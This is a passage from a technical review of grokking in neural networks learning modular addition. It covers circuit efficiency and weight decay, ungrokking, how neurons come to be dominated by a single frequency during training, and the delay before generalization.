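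Varma and colleagues prove the rule for any number of circuits that produce the same logits on the training data. With a squared-norm penalty and κ below 2, each circuit's strength is proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). At κ = 1 the exponent is −2, so a circuit with twice the P gets a quarter of the strength, which gives the 80/20 split. For κ of 2 or more, every circuit except those with the smallest P gets zero strength. The split does not depend on the amount of weight decay.

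The theorem describes the best solution, which gradient descent may not reach. At order κ = 3, which squaring networks have, shifting 1.5% of the strength from a purely memorizing solution to the generalizing circuit raises the penalty from 4 to 4.02, and the penalty doesn't fall below 4 until about 5% has moved. Pure memorization is therefore a local minimum, even though its penalty is four times that of the best solution. A circuit with norm r produces a logit proportional to r³ but adds r² to the penalty, so when r is small enough, weight decay shrinks the circuit faster than the cross-entropy can grow it. At this order, the generalizing circuit needs a head start from early training, when the training loss is still large.

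In their simulations, Varma and colleagues set κ = 1.2, where the best split gives 8/9 of the strength to the generalizing circuit. To control how fast each circuit learns, they made its strength the product of two trainable factors. The gradient of each factor is proportional to the other, so a small starting value slows the circuit's learning. They started the second factor at 0.005 for the generalizing circuit and at 1 for the memorizing one.

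The simulated network memorized first. The generalizing circuit started to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then replaced the memorizing circuit, while the total norm fell. When the experimenters raised P_G to 4, making the generalizing circuit less efficient than the memorizing one, it never grew. When both circuits learned equally fast, test loss fell together with training loss. The simulation therefore produces grokking only when the generalizing circuit is both more efficient and slower to learn. But its circuits are fixed lookup tables, so it doesn't explain how a real network builds its circuits.

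### Why memorizing costs more as the dataset grows

A generalizing circuit always answers a new training pair correctly, so its weights can stay as they are when one is added. A memorizing circuit almost always needs extra norm to fit the new answer. Varma and colleagues conclude that the efficiency of memorizing falls as the number of training examples, D, grows, while the efficiency of generalizing stays constant.

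With only a handful of examples, memorizing should be cheaper. Somewhere in between is a critical dataset size, at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Above it, weight decay favors generalizing, and below it, memorizing. (If a task has few possible inputs, even the full table may be below the critical size.)

The squaring networks described earlier allow a rough estimate. The memorizing construction uses two neurons per training pair. With its weights optimally balanced, a margin of one on D pairs requires a squared L2 norm of about 2.38·D. The network that uses all frequencies requires about 2,047 at p = 113, whatever D is:

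| Training pairs | Share of the table | Squared norm, memorizing | Squared norm, waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3% | 952 | 2,047 |
| 860 | 7% | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| 3,830 | 30% | 9,119 | 2,047 |

The critical size for this pair of networks is 860. At the usual 30% of the table, the memorizing network needs 2.1 times the norm of the wave network, close to the ratio of 2 in the toy model. But both kinds of network can have a smaller norm than these two do, the memorizing kind by sharing neurons between pairs with the same answer and the wave kind by using fewer frequencies.

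In a homogeneous network, a circuit with a larger normalized margin needs a smaller norm to reach a margin of one. That norm is the toy model's P if we measure margins instead of logits. If P_M = 2P_G in a squaring network, which has order 3, the generalizing circuit has 2³ = 8 times the normalized margin of the memorizing one. The efficiency account and the maximum-margin account therefore rank solutions the same way for homogeneous networks. In transformers, Varma and colleagues measure only the correct logit, and they acknowledge that the loss depends on how far it exceeds the wrong ones.

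Gu and colleagues prove a version of the efficiency claim for large p. Their networks have an embedding for each input, a ReLU layer and an output layer, without biases. They consider all the smallest-norm networks that have a margin of at least one on a random subset containing a fixed fraction of the pairs. They measure a network's size by C, the product of one norm for the output weights and another for the remaining weights. The smallest squared L2 norm is 3C^(2/3).

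They show that a network with about log p frequencies can compute the full table with a norm of at most order p·√(log p). Their argument also implies that a network that fits the training pairs but gets a fixed share of the others wrong almost always has a norm of at least about p^(5/4)/√(log p). For large p the second norm is larger, so every smallest-norm network must get nearly all the unseen pairs right, even if training covers only 1% of the table.

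This result doesn't establish a critical size at p = 113 because, ignoring constants, p^(5/4)/√(log p) exceeds p·√(log p) only for p above about 5,500. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the fraction of the table that networks needed to generalize fell from 33% at p = 47 to 20% at p = 211, the direction the theory predicts. The theorem also doesn't show whether training reaches a smallest-norm network.

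### Norm at a fixed logit

Varma and colleagues measured efficiency directly by training one-layer transformers on addition mod 113 so that each contained only one kind of circuit. To get pure memorization, they replaced the training answers with random ones. To get pure generalization, they used large training sets and checked that over 95% of the size of the logits came from cosines of a + b − c. They varied the random seed, weight decay and dataset size, then compared runs with similar correct logits.

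The norm needed for a given logit rose with dataset size in the memorizing networks, while it stayed flat in the generalizing ones. This matches the prediction, but efficiency also varied widely with the starting weights, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than the generalizing ones. Varma and colleagues suspect that a generalizing network's efficiency depends on which frequencies it uses.

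Memorizing more examples also required more training time on a different task. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026), So, Lee and No trained small transformers to write out the table of scores that a standard method computes when aligning two DNA-like strings. They added four random bits to each answer, and the network could learn these bits only by memorizing them. With more training examples, the network took longer to memorize the bits and fitted the much longer table of scores first.

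Dataset size may matter only because larger datasets usually contain more examples per rule. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) applies the efficiency account to transformers that learn basic facts together with facts that follow from them. A memorizing circuit has to store every inferred fact separately, while a generalizing circuit has to store at most twice the number of basic facts. Raising the ratio of inferred to basic facts makes generalizing relatively more efficient. Adding facts of both kinds in the same proportion doesn't have this effect, and it didn't speed up grokking in these experiments.

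### Ungrokking

If dataset size determines which circuit is more efficient, removing training examples should undo grokking. Varma and colleagues predicted this, then tested it. They trained transformers on the full table until test accuracy was 100%, then continued training on a small part of the same table. This smaller set contained no new examples, so nothing in it contradicted the network's solution.

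When the remaining part was small enough, test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. Varma and colleagues named this ungrokking. Final test accuracy has a sharp threshold in the size of the remaining dataset, and is around 70% at 800 to 1,000 pairs. That range includes the estimate of 860 above, though the agreement is partly luck, because the transformer has ReLU neurons, attention and only a few frequencies. The results are almost the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts. They also saw ungrokking on other modular and permutation tasks, and for most of them the threshold again did not depend on weight decay.

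This is stronger evidence than the fall in norm during ordinary grokking, which is consistent with many explanations. If longer training simply led to better solutions, we would not expect a network to lose a perfect solution when some of its data is removed.

An experiment in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) seems to conflict with the finding on weight decay. Kataria trained networks with two hidden layers in 384 configurations on addition mod 113 and division mod 97. Nearly all the networks with a weight decay of 1 or more generalized within 150,000 steps, compared with fewer than 60% of those with a weight decay of 0.1. Kataria conjectures that memorization becomes stable below a critical strength of weight decay.

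However, Kataria's networks started from random weights and trained for a limited number of steps, whereas the ungrokking experiments started from networks that already had a generalizing circuit. In Kataria's fit, networks generalize more slowly when weight decay is weaker, so some of the failed runs may have stopped too early. The results are compatible if weight decay affects how soon a network reaches the efficient circuit but not which circuit is more efficient.

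### Semi-grokking

Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits are about equally efficient. The network may end up with either one, or with a mixture of both and middling test accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. Their theory does not predict which of these happens, so they trained 200 transformers from scratch, with ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 pairs.

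At least six runs clearly showed semi-grokking at the end of training, including one at 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. In one run on 1,532 pairs, test accuracy was about 55% for ten million epochs, then rose to 100% as the norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues speculate that the network had learned a second generalizing circuit, which was more efficient but took longer to learn.

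The toy model does not easily explain lasting mixtures. It requires κ below 2 for a mixture, but even a two-layer ReLU network is homogeneous of order 2, and the transformer has more layers. The toy model also assumes that both circuits give the same logits on every training pair. In a real network, the memorizing circuit could store only the pairs on which the waves have a small margin. A mixture may then need a smaller weight norm than either circuit alone.

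The critical dataset size also depends on where training starts. For a test accuracy of about 70%, networks trained from scratch needed around 2,000 pairs, while networks that had already generalized needed only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call a single critical size "oversimplified". They also trained networks on small datasets from both starting points, and those that started with a generalizing circuit always ended with lower training loss. This could be because memorization is a local minimum, or because the networks trained from scratch were still improving very slowly.

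### Sparse and dense subnetworks

The efficiency account treats the two circuits as separate parts of the network. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked for such parts in networks that learn sparse parity. Their networks had 1,000 ReLU neurons and were trained on 1,000 examples, in which only three of the 40 inputs determined the label. At each point in training, they removed the neurons with the smallest input weights as long as the predictions stayed the same.

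When the network generalized, the number of neurons it needed dropped by orders of magnitude. In five runs, the final subnetworks had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. These neurons had a similar average norm to the others until shortly before the network generalized. Their norm then grew rapidly while that of the other neurons slowly decayed, and the small subnetwork came to determine the whole network's predictions.

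This fits the idea that norm moves from one circuit to another, and it shows how some weights can grow while weight decay lowers the rest. It doesn't show that the winning subnetwork is the most efficient, because Merrill and colleagues did not compare norms at equal outputs. Eight neurons are enough to recognize each combination of the three relevant inputs separately. Merrill and colleagues also construct solutions with six and four neurons, but none of their trained networks ended up with four.

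They also found that the earlier, dense network is "not exactly memorizing". In two-layer transformers trained on modular addition, test accuracy before grokking was about equal to the share of test pairs whose swapped version was in the training set. The networks had already learned that a + b = b + a. On division, where the order matters, test accuracy before grokking was close to zero. A network can't use this shortcut when the answers are random, so the networks Varma and colleagues trained on random answers may need larger weights than networks that memorize real sums.

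### Does the norm have to fall?

In Kataria's experiments, the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization in all 14 tracked runs that had a delay, with a median ratio of 0.42. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the squared norm on modular tasks was 7.5 to 28.5 times as large after memorization as after generalization. On sparse parity, the final norm was the larger of the two, and the network generalized without a delay in all 15 runs. These ratios suggest a large difference in efficiency on modular tasks, but they are only a rough measure because the networks being compared may have different logits.

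The norm can also rise as a network generalizes. According to *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024), this happens when the network starts to generalize before it has finished memorizing. This is compatible with the efficiency account, since the network is then adding a circuit to reduce a training loss that is still high, instead of replacing one that already fits the data.

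In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) held the total weight norm at a chosen value by rescaling the weights after each training step. Their networks still generalized, though more slowly at larger norms. A network therefore doesn't need to shrink to some critical norm before it can generalize, but efficiency could still matter. Even with the total norm fixed, moving norm to the more efficient circuit produces larger logits and so lowers the training loss.

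Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their account is that networks sometimes grok without any weight decay, as in the million-step run of Power and colleagues. They think this makes the explanation incomplete but not wrong. In their view, another effect, such as the implicit bias of gradient descent, also favors the generalizing circuit, and the speed of the transition depends on the sum of this effect and weight decay. That would explain why grokking slows down as weight decay gets weaker but can still happen without it.

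This reply is plausible for homogeneous networks trained with gradient descent, because the implicit bias then favors large normalized margins, and therefore the same solutions as an L2 penalty. It is less plausible for Adam, which favors large margins in a different norm. Varma and colleagues did not test it, and they measured efficiency in networks trained with weight decay.

In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) reject weight decay and falling norms as the primary explanation for grokking. They trained a transformer on addition mod 113 until it generalized, then used its output probabilities to help train a second one on addition mod 107. With 20% of the pairs, the second network failed to generalize from the correct answers alone, but it generalized when the first network's probabilities were used too, even without weight decay and with a rising norm. They describe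 this as grokking below the critical data size, which they put at about 25% of all pairs.

Without this help, their networks did not grok on 25% of the table or less, but training ran for a limited number of steps, so this may not be the size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Twenty percent of the table mod 107 is about 2,290 pairs, more than in any of the semi-grokking runs at p = 113. The first network's probabilities also give the second one information that the correct answers don't contain. The experiment shows that a network can generalize while its norm rises, but not that memorizing was the more efficient option on that dataset.

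The L2 norm may also be the wrong measure in some networks. Layer normalization, which many transformers use, rescales activations to a standard size, so the weights before it can shrink without changing the logits. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, added layer normalization at different points in one-layer transformers. Its position strongly affected how soon the networks generalized, although the main variants all learned Fourier features.

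Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, rank solutions by their local learning coefficient instead of their norm. The coefficient is lower when the weights can vary in more ways with little effect on the loss. They derive formulas for it in networks of squaring neurons and propose that grokking is a move from a memorizing solution with a high coefficient to a generalizing one with a low coefficient. A generalizing solution could have both a smaller norm and a lower coefficient, so evidence for one ranking does not refute the other.

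The third ingredient, slow learning, is the least developed part of the account. Varma and colleagues build it into their toy model by choosing the starting values and leave open why generalizing circuits develop more slowly in real networks. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures the times for memorizing and generalizing separately and tests whether the model size at which the two times cross predicts where grokking begins. In the experiments that varied weight decay, only 19 of 42 combinations of prime and weight decay gave a usable comparison. In those, the crossing point predicted where grokking begins no better than the prime and weight decay alone.

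## How does a neuron end up with one frequency during training?

The circuit-efficiency account assumes that the memorizing and generalizing circuits already exist, and the maximum-margin theorem describes a network after training, so neither explains how a neuron comes to have one frequency. A neuron starts training with random weights, in which all frequencies have roughly similar strengths. Two papers from 2026 analyze how it changes from there, assuming that all the weights are still small. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* covers training without weight decay and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* covers training with it, so comparing them shows which effects depend on weight decay.

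### The equations for one frequency

When all the weights are tiny, the logits are too, and the network gives each of the p answers a probability close to 1/p. For each input pair, gradient descent then pushes the correct logit up with a force of about 1 − 1/p and each wrong logit down with a force of about 1/p. These forces hardly depend on the network's current output, so each neuron trains almost independently of the others.

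Take a squaring neuron with input weights u and v and output weights w, trained on the full table. As in the margin proof, only the product u(a)·v(b)·w(a + b) matters on average. The gradient therefore changes u(a) in proportion to

(average over b of v(b)·w(a + b)) − (average of v)·(average of w).

After a Fourier transform, this and the matching formulas for v and w become three equations for each nonzero frequency:

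dû/dt = C·ŵ·v̂* − λû

dv̂/dt = C·ŵ·û* − λv̂

dŵ/dt = C·û·v̂ − λŵ

Here û, v̂ and ŵ are the neuron's coefficients at that frequency, the star reverses a coefficient's phase, and C is a positive constant that depends on p and the activation. Each coefficient grows with the product of the other two, and weight decay shrinks it at a rate of λ times its value. Coefficients at other frequencies do not appear, so the frequencies in a neuron evolve independently as long as the weights stay small.

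For a smooth activation, C is proportional to the second derivative at zero, because only the squared term of the activation multiplies a function of a by a function of b. The function tanh has no squared term, so its C is zero. In the experiments of *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, tanh networks generalized very poorly and linear ones could hardly fit their training data, while squaring and ReLU networks generalized well with suitable weight decay. (ReLU has a kink at zero, so the derivation doesn't cover it, although its neurons behaved much like those with a smooth activation.)

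### Why the waves come from the data

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* writes the weights as waves from the outset, which leaves open why waves are the right components. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives them from the training data. For each first number a, it writes the sums as a p × p table, with a 1 in row b and column (a + b) mod p for each second number b. With p = 5 and a = 2, the table sends 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 to 2, 3, 4, 0, 1, a cyclic shift by two places. To leading order, the data affect the gradient only through these shifts.

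The shifts share a set of eigenvectors, which are vectors that a matrix only multiplies by a number. Suppose shifting a vector q by one place multiplies it by ω, so that q(n + 1) = ω·q(n). Shifting p times returns q to where it started, so ω^p = 1. The possible values of ω are exp(2πik/p), and the corresponding vectors are the Fourier waves. Every other shift repeats the shift by one, so these waves are its eigenvectors too. Shifting a cosine wave therefore changes its phase but not its frequency.

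The same calculation gives different features for XOR. The XOR of two numbers has a 1 in each binary place where their digits differ, so 5 XOR 3 is 6. For the numbers 0 to 63, the shared eigenvectors of the tables are Hadamard vectors, whose entries differ only in sign. In a network trained on XOR, each neuron that grew was dominated by one Hadamard vector, as the calculation predicts.

### Growth without weight decay

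The equations are easiest to solve in the balanced case, where û, v̂ and ŵ have the same size r and their phases are aligned. All three then reduce to

r′ = Cr² − λr.

Without weight decay, the solution is r(t) = r(0)/(1 − C·r(0)·t), which diverges to infinity at time 1/(C·r(0)). Let C = 1, and suppose one frequency in a neuron starts at 0.12 and another at 0.08. The first diverges at time 8.3 and the second at 12.5. When the first diverges, the second has grown only to 0.24.

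Real weights do not become infinite, because the equation only applies while they are small. But the ratio between the two frequencies' r values grows well before that limit. Each frequency's relative growth rate r′/r is Cr, so the one with 1.5 times the r also has 1.5 times the relative growth rate. By time 8, the ratio has risen from 1.5 to 13.5. If growth were exponential, with r′ = Cr, the ratio would stay at 1.5 and the neuron would keep its initial mixture of frequencies.

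### What weight decay adds

With weight decay, r′ = r(Cr − λ), so a frequency grows only if it starts above λ/C. For λ = 0.1 this threshold is 0.1, which lies between the two starting values:

| Time | Start 0.12, λ = 0 | Start 0.08, λ = 0 | Start 0.12, λ = 0.1 | Start 0.08, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
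| 16 | escaped | escaped | 0.57 | 0.04 |

The larger frequency now takes until time 17.9 to escape, more than twice as long, and the smaller one dies out.

Weight decay does not choose the winner, however. The ratio of two frequencies of sizes r₁ and r₂ grows at the relative rate C(r₁ − r₂), in which λ cancels. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* shows that this holds beyond the balanced case. Let s be the time at which a frequency would escape if λ were 0 and C were 1. With weight decay, it escapes only if s is less than C/λ, and it does so at time

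t = −(1/λ)·ln(1 − λs/C).

Since t increases with s, the frequencies that still escape do so in the same order as before. In the example, C/λ = 10, so the frequency with s = 8.3 escapes and the one with s = 12.5 does not.

A neuron can therefore become dominated by one frequency without any weight decay. With weight decay, frequencies below the threshold shrink instead of continuing to grow slowly, and if no frequency in a neuron is above the threshold, the whole neuron shrinks to zero. Weight decay also evens out the three waves, because the differences between the squared sizes of û, v̂ and ŵ shrink by a factor of exp(−2λt) with it but stay constant without it. The best neuron in the margin proof has three waves of equal height.

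### Starting size and phase

Random starting weights rarely have aligned phases. Let δ be the misalignment, the sum of the two input phases minus the output phase. If the three sizes are equal, the equations become

r′ = Cr²·cos δ − λr

δ′ = −3Cr·sin δ.

If a frequency starts more than a quarter turn out of alignment, its amplitude shrinks at first because cos δ is negative. Meanwhile, δ moves toward zero, and it moves faster when r is larger. Weight decay does not appear in the second equation because it shrinks a wave without shifting it sideways.

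Without weight decay, r³·sin δ stays constant, so a frequency can't grow much without becoming aligned. Doubling r divides sin δ by eight, which reduces a misalignment of 60° to about 6°. The phases are therefore nearly aligned while the weights are still of the same order of magnitude as at the start. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* proves a similar conservation law for neurons that apply the same weights to both inputs.

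Misalignment delays a frequency, and a larger starting size can make up for the delay. Solving the two equations without weight decay gives the size at which a misaligned frequency escapes at the same time as an aligned one of size 1:

| Starting misalignment | Starting size needed |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1 |
| 60° | 1.08 |
| 90° | 1.21 |
| 120° | 1.46 |
| 150° | 2.04 |

The same factors multiply the threshold λ/C. In the example with λ = 0.1, a frequency that starts at 0.12 escapes if its misalignment is 60° but dies out if its misalignment is 90°, because the threshold is then 0.121.

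*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* calls this the lottery ticket mechanism, because a frequency's starting size and misalignment determine whether it comes to dominate the neuron. The experimenters tracked all the frequencies in one neuron and found that the dominant one had started out comparatively large and well aligned. They also ran the dynamics for 10,000 steps from a grid of starting values, and frequencies that started larger and less misaligned ended up stronger.

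The theorem behind the mechanism covers only squaring neurons trained on the full table without weight decay, and it assumes that all the frequencies in a neuron start at the same size κ with random phases. Under these conditions, the frequency with the smallest misalignment dominates after a time of order (log p)/(pκ), with a probability that approaches one as p grows. The proof compares the trajectories of two frequencies that start at the same size and shows that the better aligned one never becomes the smaller. The theorem does not cover differences in starting size, so the evidence for their role comes from the simulations and from special cases such as the balanced one.

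The paper also blames differences in starting alignment between neurons for the unstable training of squaring networks.

### Learning one frequency after another

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, describe the same kind of growth at the level of the whole network. They divide the neurons of a two-layer network into dormant ones, which are still too small to affect the output, and active ones. Training alternates between two steps:

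1. Each dormant neuron turns toward the weights whose output best matches the remaining error, while its norm slowly grows. The first to reach a norm of about one becomes active.
2. The active neurons adjust together until they have reduced the error as far as they can. The loss drops, and the dormant neurons now respond to a different error.

The loss falls like a staircase, with a long plateau before each drop.

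For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues analyze squaring neurons trained with squared error on the full table, again without weight decay. They represent the number a as a fixed list x shifted by a places, so the inputs need not be one-hot vectors. If x has strength |x̂(k)| at frequency k, the constant C for that frequency is proportional to |x̂(k)|³, so halving the strength divides C by eight. The network should therefore learn the strongest frequency first. They tested this at p = 20 with 18 neurons and a list made of three waves, with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5 at frequencies 1, 3 and 5. The network learned the three frequencies in that order, and the alternating procedure closely reproduced the training curves. Six neurons are enough to fit one frequency as well as possible, two fewer than in the maximum-margin construction.

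Their theorem on the first step states that the output of a norm-one neuron best matches the error when the neuron has a single frequency, the strongest in x, and its phases are aligned. The theorem also states that there are no other local maxima, but this can't be right. Moving a small share ε² of a single-frequency neuron's squared norm to another frequency lowers the match in proportion to ε² and raises it only in proportion to ε³, so the neuron is at a local maximum even if its frequency is weak. Which maximum a neuron reaches depends on where it starts. In the balanced, aligned case, the frequency with the largest value of C·r(0) escapes first. With strengths of 10 and 5, the weaker frequency would need to start more than eight times as large as the stronger one.

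A one-hot vector is equally strong at every frequency, so C is the same for all of them and the input encoding does not favor learning any frequency before another. The starting weights therefore determine which frequency the neuron ends up with, as in the lottery ticket mechanism.

### Weight decay with mislabeled examples

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* varies the weight decay in a network with 2,000 neurons at p = 113. The activation is GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Training uses 80% of the table, and the experimenters replaced 10% of the training labels with random answers. The results depend strongly on λ:

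| λ | Correctly labeled training pairs | Mislabeled training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fitted | fitted | 0% correct |
| 0.0001 | almost all fitted | almost all fitted | almost all correct |
| 0.0005 | fitted | forgotten | generalizes well |
| 0.001 | training fails | training fails | training fails |

Too much weight decay shrinks all the weights to zero. The threshold predicts this failure at the strongest setting if no frequency in any neuron starts above it.

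The measurements of individual neurons also fit the threshold. Most neurons' norms shrank toward zero during training. The few neurons whose norms grew had most of their strength at one frequency. In the 100 neurons with the most concentrated frequencies, the gradient that increased the norm came almost entirely from the correctly labeled pairs. Random labels do not line up along any wave, so on average they only dilute the gradient from the correct ones. According to the paper's estimate, a share α of random labels multiplies C by 1 − α, so replacing 10% of the labels raises the threshold by 11%.

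The result at λ = 0 is harder to explain, because the equations allow a single frequency to take over a neuron without weight decay, yet this network got no test pairs right. The paper also reports no generalization in runs that varied the scale of the starting weights when weight decay was absent or too small. Frequencies growing at different speeds was therefore not enough for the network to generalize from this partly mislabeled training set.

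During the first 100 epochs, the loss fell faster on mislabeled pairs, which the network can only memorize, than on correctly labeled ones. The paper explains this by counting training pairs that share both an input number and a label, because such pairs reinforce each other. Two different correctly labeled pairs that share an input number never share a label, because changing only b changes a + b. In a full table with 10% random labels, a mislabeled pair has about two reinforcing partners on average, and a correctly labeled pair has about 0.2.

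The values of λ in the table are not directly comparable with those in the equations, because the equations describe gradient descent and the experiments used Adam with coupled weight decay. With AdamW, similar results required about 1,000 times as much weight decay.

### Trajectory and optimum

The maximum-margin theorem, which compares finished networks, gives the same kind of neuron. The two results agree because gradient descent on small weights increases the same average margin that the proof maximizes.

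But the two explanations have different requirements. The theorem holds for any starting weights, but it requires the L2,3 norm and training that finds the best network as λ goes to zero. The small-weight equations require neither, and they apply early in training, when the margin is still close to zero. They can also predict which frequency a particular neuron will have, because their outcome depends on the starting weights. The theorem can't predict this, because swapping the frequencies of two equally large groups of neurons leaves the margin unchanged.

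*Probability-Signature Dynamics* tested such predictions at p = 7 with 50 GELU neurons by running the simplified equations and the real network from the same starting weights. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and for 93% of these, the frequency was the same in both runs. That is well above the one third expected from guessing among the three frequencies available at p = 7, though the test is small.

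The theorem in turn covers how the frequencies are distributed across neurons, which the small-weight equations leave to chance. With one-hot inputs, each frequency is equally likely to dominate a given neuron, so a wide network will probably contain all of them, as the theorem requires. But if weight decay left only 100 neurons at p = 113, about nine of the 56 frequencies would be missing on average. The equations provide no way to fill these gaps, because they treat each neuron as learning independently of the others.

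### Where the small-weight approximation stops

The approximation requires output probabilities close to 1/p. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* proves that in a squaring network with M neurons and no weight larger than ε, each probability differs from 1/p by a relative error of at most exp(8Mε³) − 1. With 512 neurons and weights of up to 0.02, this bound is about 3%. If the weights grow to 0.1, it rises to about 59, which is too large to be useful. The bound describes the worst case, but it shows that the proof holds only while the weights stay small. Kunin and colleagues likewise stop treating a neuron as independent when its norm reaches about one, because it then changes the error that the other neurons respond to.

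Missing training pairs cause a different problem, because the averages that separate the frequencies no longer cancel exactly. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* bounds the resulting error in the gradient. For GELU, which has a nonzero slope at zero, this bound shrinks in proportion to the weights, while the gradient's main term shrinks in proportion to their square. Smaller starting weights therefore improve the approximation when the network trains on the full table, but may worsen it when some pairs are missing. In the paper's experiments, the simplified gradient reached a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the real one (1 means the same direction).

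The approximation does not hold at all when the starting weights are large. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev, 2026) studies a model that multiplies three sets of weights, much like û, v̂ and ŵ, on a problem closely related to modular addition. With large starting weights, the model's initial output is much larger than the target, and gradient descent shrinks that output toward zero for most of training.

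Even when training starts from small weights, the equations do not determine the winning frequency's final size or when the network generalizes. Once the network fits its training pairs, the gradient shrinks while λ stays the same. In effect, C falls and the threshold λ/C rises, so weight decay can later remove frequencies that survived at the start.

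## What happens between fitting the training data and generalizing, and what sets the delay?

After a network gets every training pair right, its weights can keep changing for thousands or even millions of steps. The small-weight equations no longer apply in this period, but weight decay still shrinks every weight by the same fraction at each step.

### Moving along the zero-loss manifold

Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, illustrates the period after fitting with a three-weight model. The model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ and is trained on a single example, 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The squared error is zero whenever w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 3, so the model's zero-loss manifold is a plane. Only one point on this plane, (1, 1, 1), gives the correct sum for any three inputs.

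Suppose the weights start at (2, −1, −1). The error has the same gradient for all three weights, so training raises each by about 1 and reaches (3, 0, 0). The model now fits its example but ignores two of its inputs. Weight decay pulls the weights toward zero, in the direction (−3, 0, 0), which we can split into two parts:

(−3, 0, 0) = (−1, −1, −1) + (−2, 1, 1).

The part (−1, −1, −1) is perpendicular to the plane, and the error gradient cancels it almost immediately. The part (−2, 1, 1) lies within the plane, where the error stays at zero, so no error gradient opposes it. It points at (1, 1, 1), the point of the plane nearest to zero. As the weights move there, their norm falls from 3 to about 1.73 and the model learns to add.

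Other movements within the plane also reduce the norm, such as moving from (3, 0, 0) in the direction (−1, 1, 0), which reduces it 13% more slowly for the same distance. Musat argues that weight decay follows the steepest of these directions. In four runs from different starting points, the model first moved to the plane and then straight toward the solution with the smallest norm. In a two-weight version, weaker decay kept the model closer to zero loss but made it slower to generalize.

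In a neural network, the zero-loss manifold is usually curved, but the same argument applies close to it. Weight decay holds the network at a distance from the manifold roughly proportional to λ, so the loss gradient there is also of order λ. Musat proves that this gradient becomes perpendicular to the manifold as the distance shrinks. Its component along the manifold is therefore only of order λ², while the component of weight decay along the manifold is of order λ. For small λ, weight decay alone determines how the network moves along the manifold. Musat notes that Boursier and colleagues independently reached a very similar result, proving that training splits into a fast approach to the manifold and a slow drift along it.

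The theorem assumes squared error, a smooth activation and infinitely small steps. It also requires at least as many weights as training outputs, and some common setups have fewer. For example, a squaring network with 512 neurons has 173,568 weights at p = 113, but training on 30% of the table gives it 432,790 outputs to fit. With cross-entropy there is no zero-loss manifold, because the loss never reaches zero at finite weights. The closest equivalent is finding the smallest weights that give every training pair a margin of at least one.

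Musat tested the predicted direction on five small ReLU networks that learned addition mod 11 with squared error. The test set was 7 of the 66 unordered pairs (the paper incorrectly gives 77). The weight changes matched the steepest norm-reducing direction most closely while the networks were generalizing.

A second experiment shows more directly that norm reduction can produce Fourier features. Musat assumed that the output weights of a two-layer network are always the smallest ones that fit the training data, given the current input weights. The input weights then move so as to reduce

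λ·(squared norm of the input weights + squared norm of the smallest output weights that fit).

The training error is zero throughout, so it does not appear in this expression. The expression favors input weights that are small and produce activations that small output weights can map to the correct answers. The factor λ multiplies the whole expression, so stronger weight decay speeds up the movement without changing its path.

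Musat simulated this equation at p = 37 with 512 ReLU neurons and 70% of the unordered pairs. In five runs, test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and was perfect after about 2,000. In the run Musat analyzed in detail, the input weights for each frequency formed a circle, and different frequencies used different sets of neurons. Unlike ordinary training, the simulation recomputes the best output weights at every step. But it shows that reducing the norm at zero loss is enough to produce both the delay and the waves.

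### From a kernel predictor to a large margin

Musat's analysis gives the direction of movement but no formula for how long the network takes to generalize. Lyu and colleagues derive one for homogeneous networks that start with large weights. They multiply a fixed set of starting weights by a large number α and use a weight decay λ that shrinks as a power of 1/α. In the limit of large α, the network changes its behavior at time

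T = (ln α)/λ,

measured in gradient-flow time, which is the number of steps times the learning rate. For any small fraction c, at time (1 − c)·T the network still gives the same answers as the kernel predictor with the largest margin. By time (1 + c)·T its weights have reached the direction of a KKT point of the minimum-norm problem. Since c can be as small as we like, the switch takes up a vanishing share of the total time.

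For α = 100 and λ = 0.0001, T is about 46,000. Doubling λ halves T to about 23,000. Squaring α to 10,000, with λ still at 0.0001, doubles T to about 92,000, because ln(α²) = 2·ln α. The delay is therefore much more sensitive to the weight decay than to the size of the starting weights.

The formula for the delay, (ln α)/λ, comes from how weight decay shrinks the starting weights. After time t, their scale is about α·exp(−λt). In a homogeneous network of order ν, the outputs scale with the weight scale to the power ν, so while the weights are large, a tiny change in their direction is enough to fit the training data. The network's features barely change from their starting values, so it acts as a kernel predictor and gets few unseen sums right. At time (ln α)/λ, the weight scale has fallen to one. Small changes in direction are no longer enough, and the network can keep fitting the training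 data only by changing its features.

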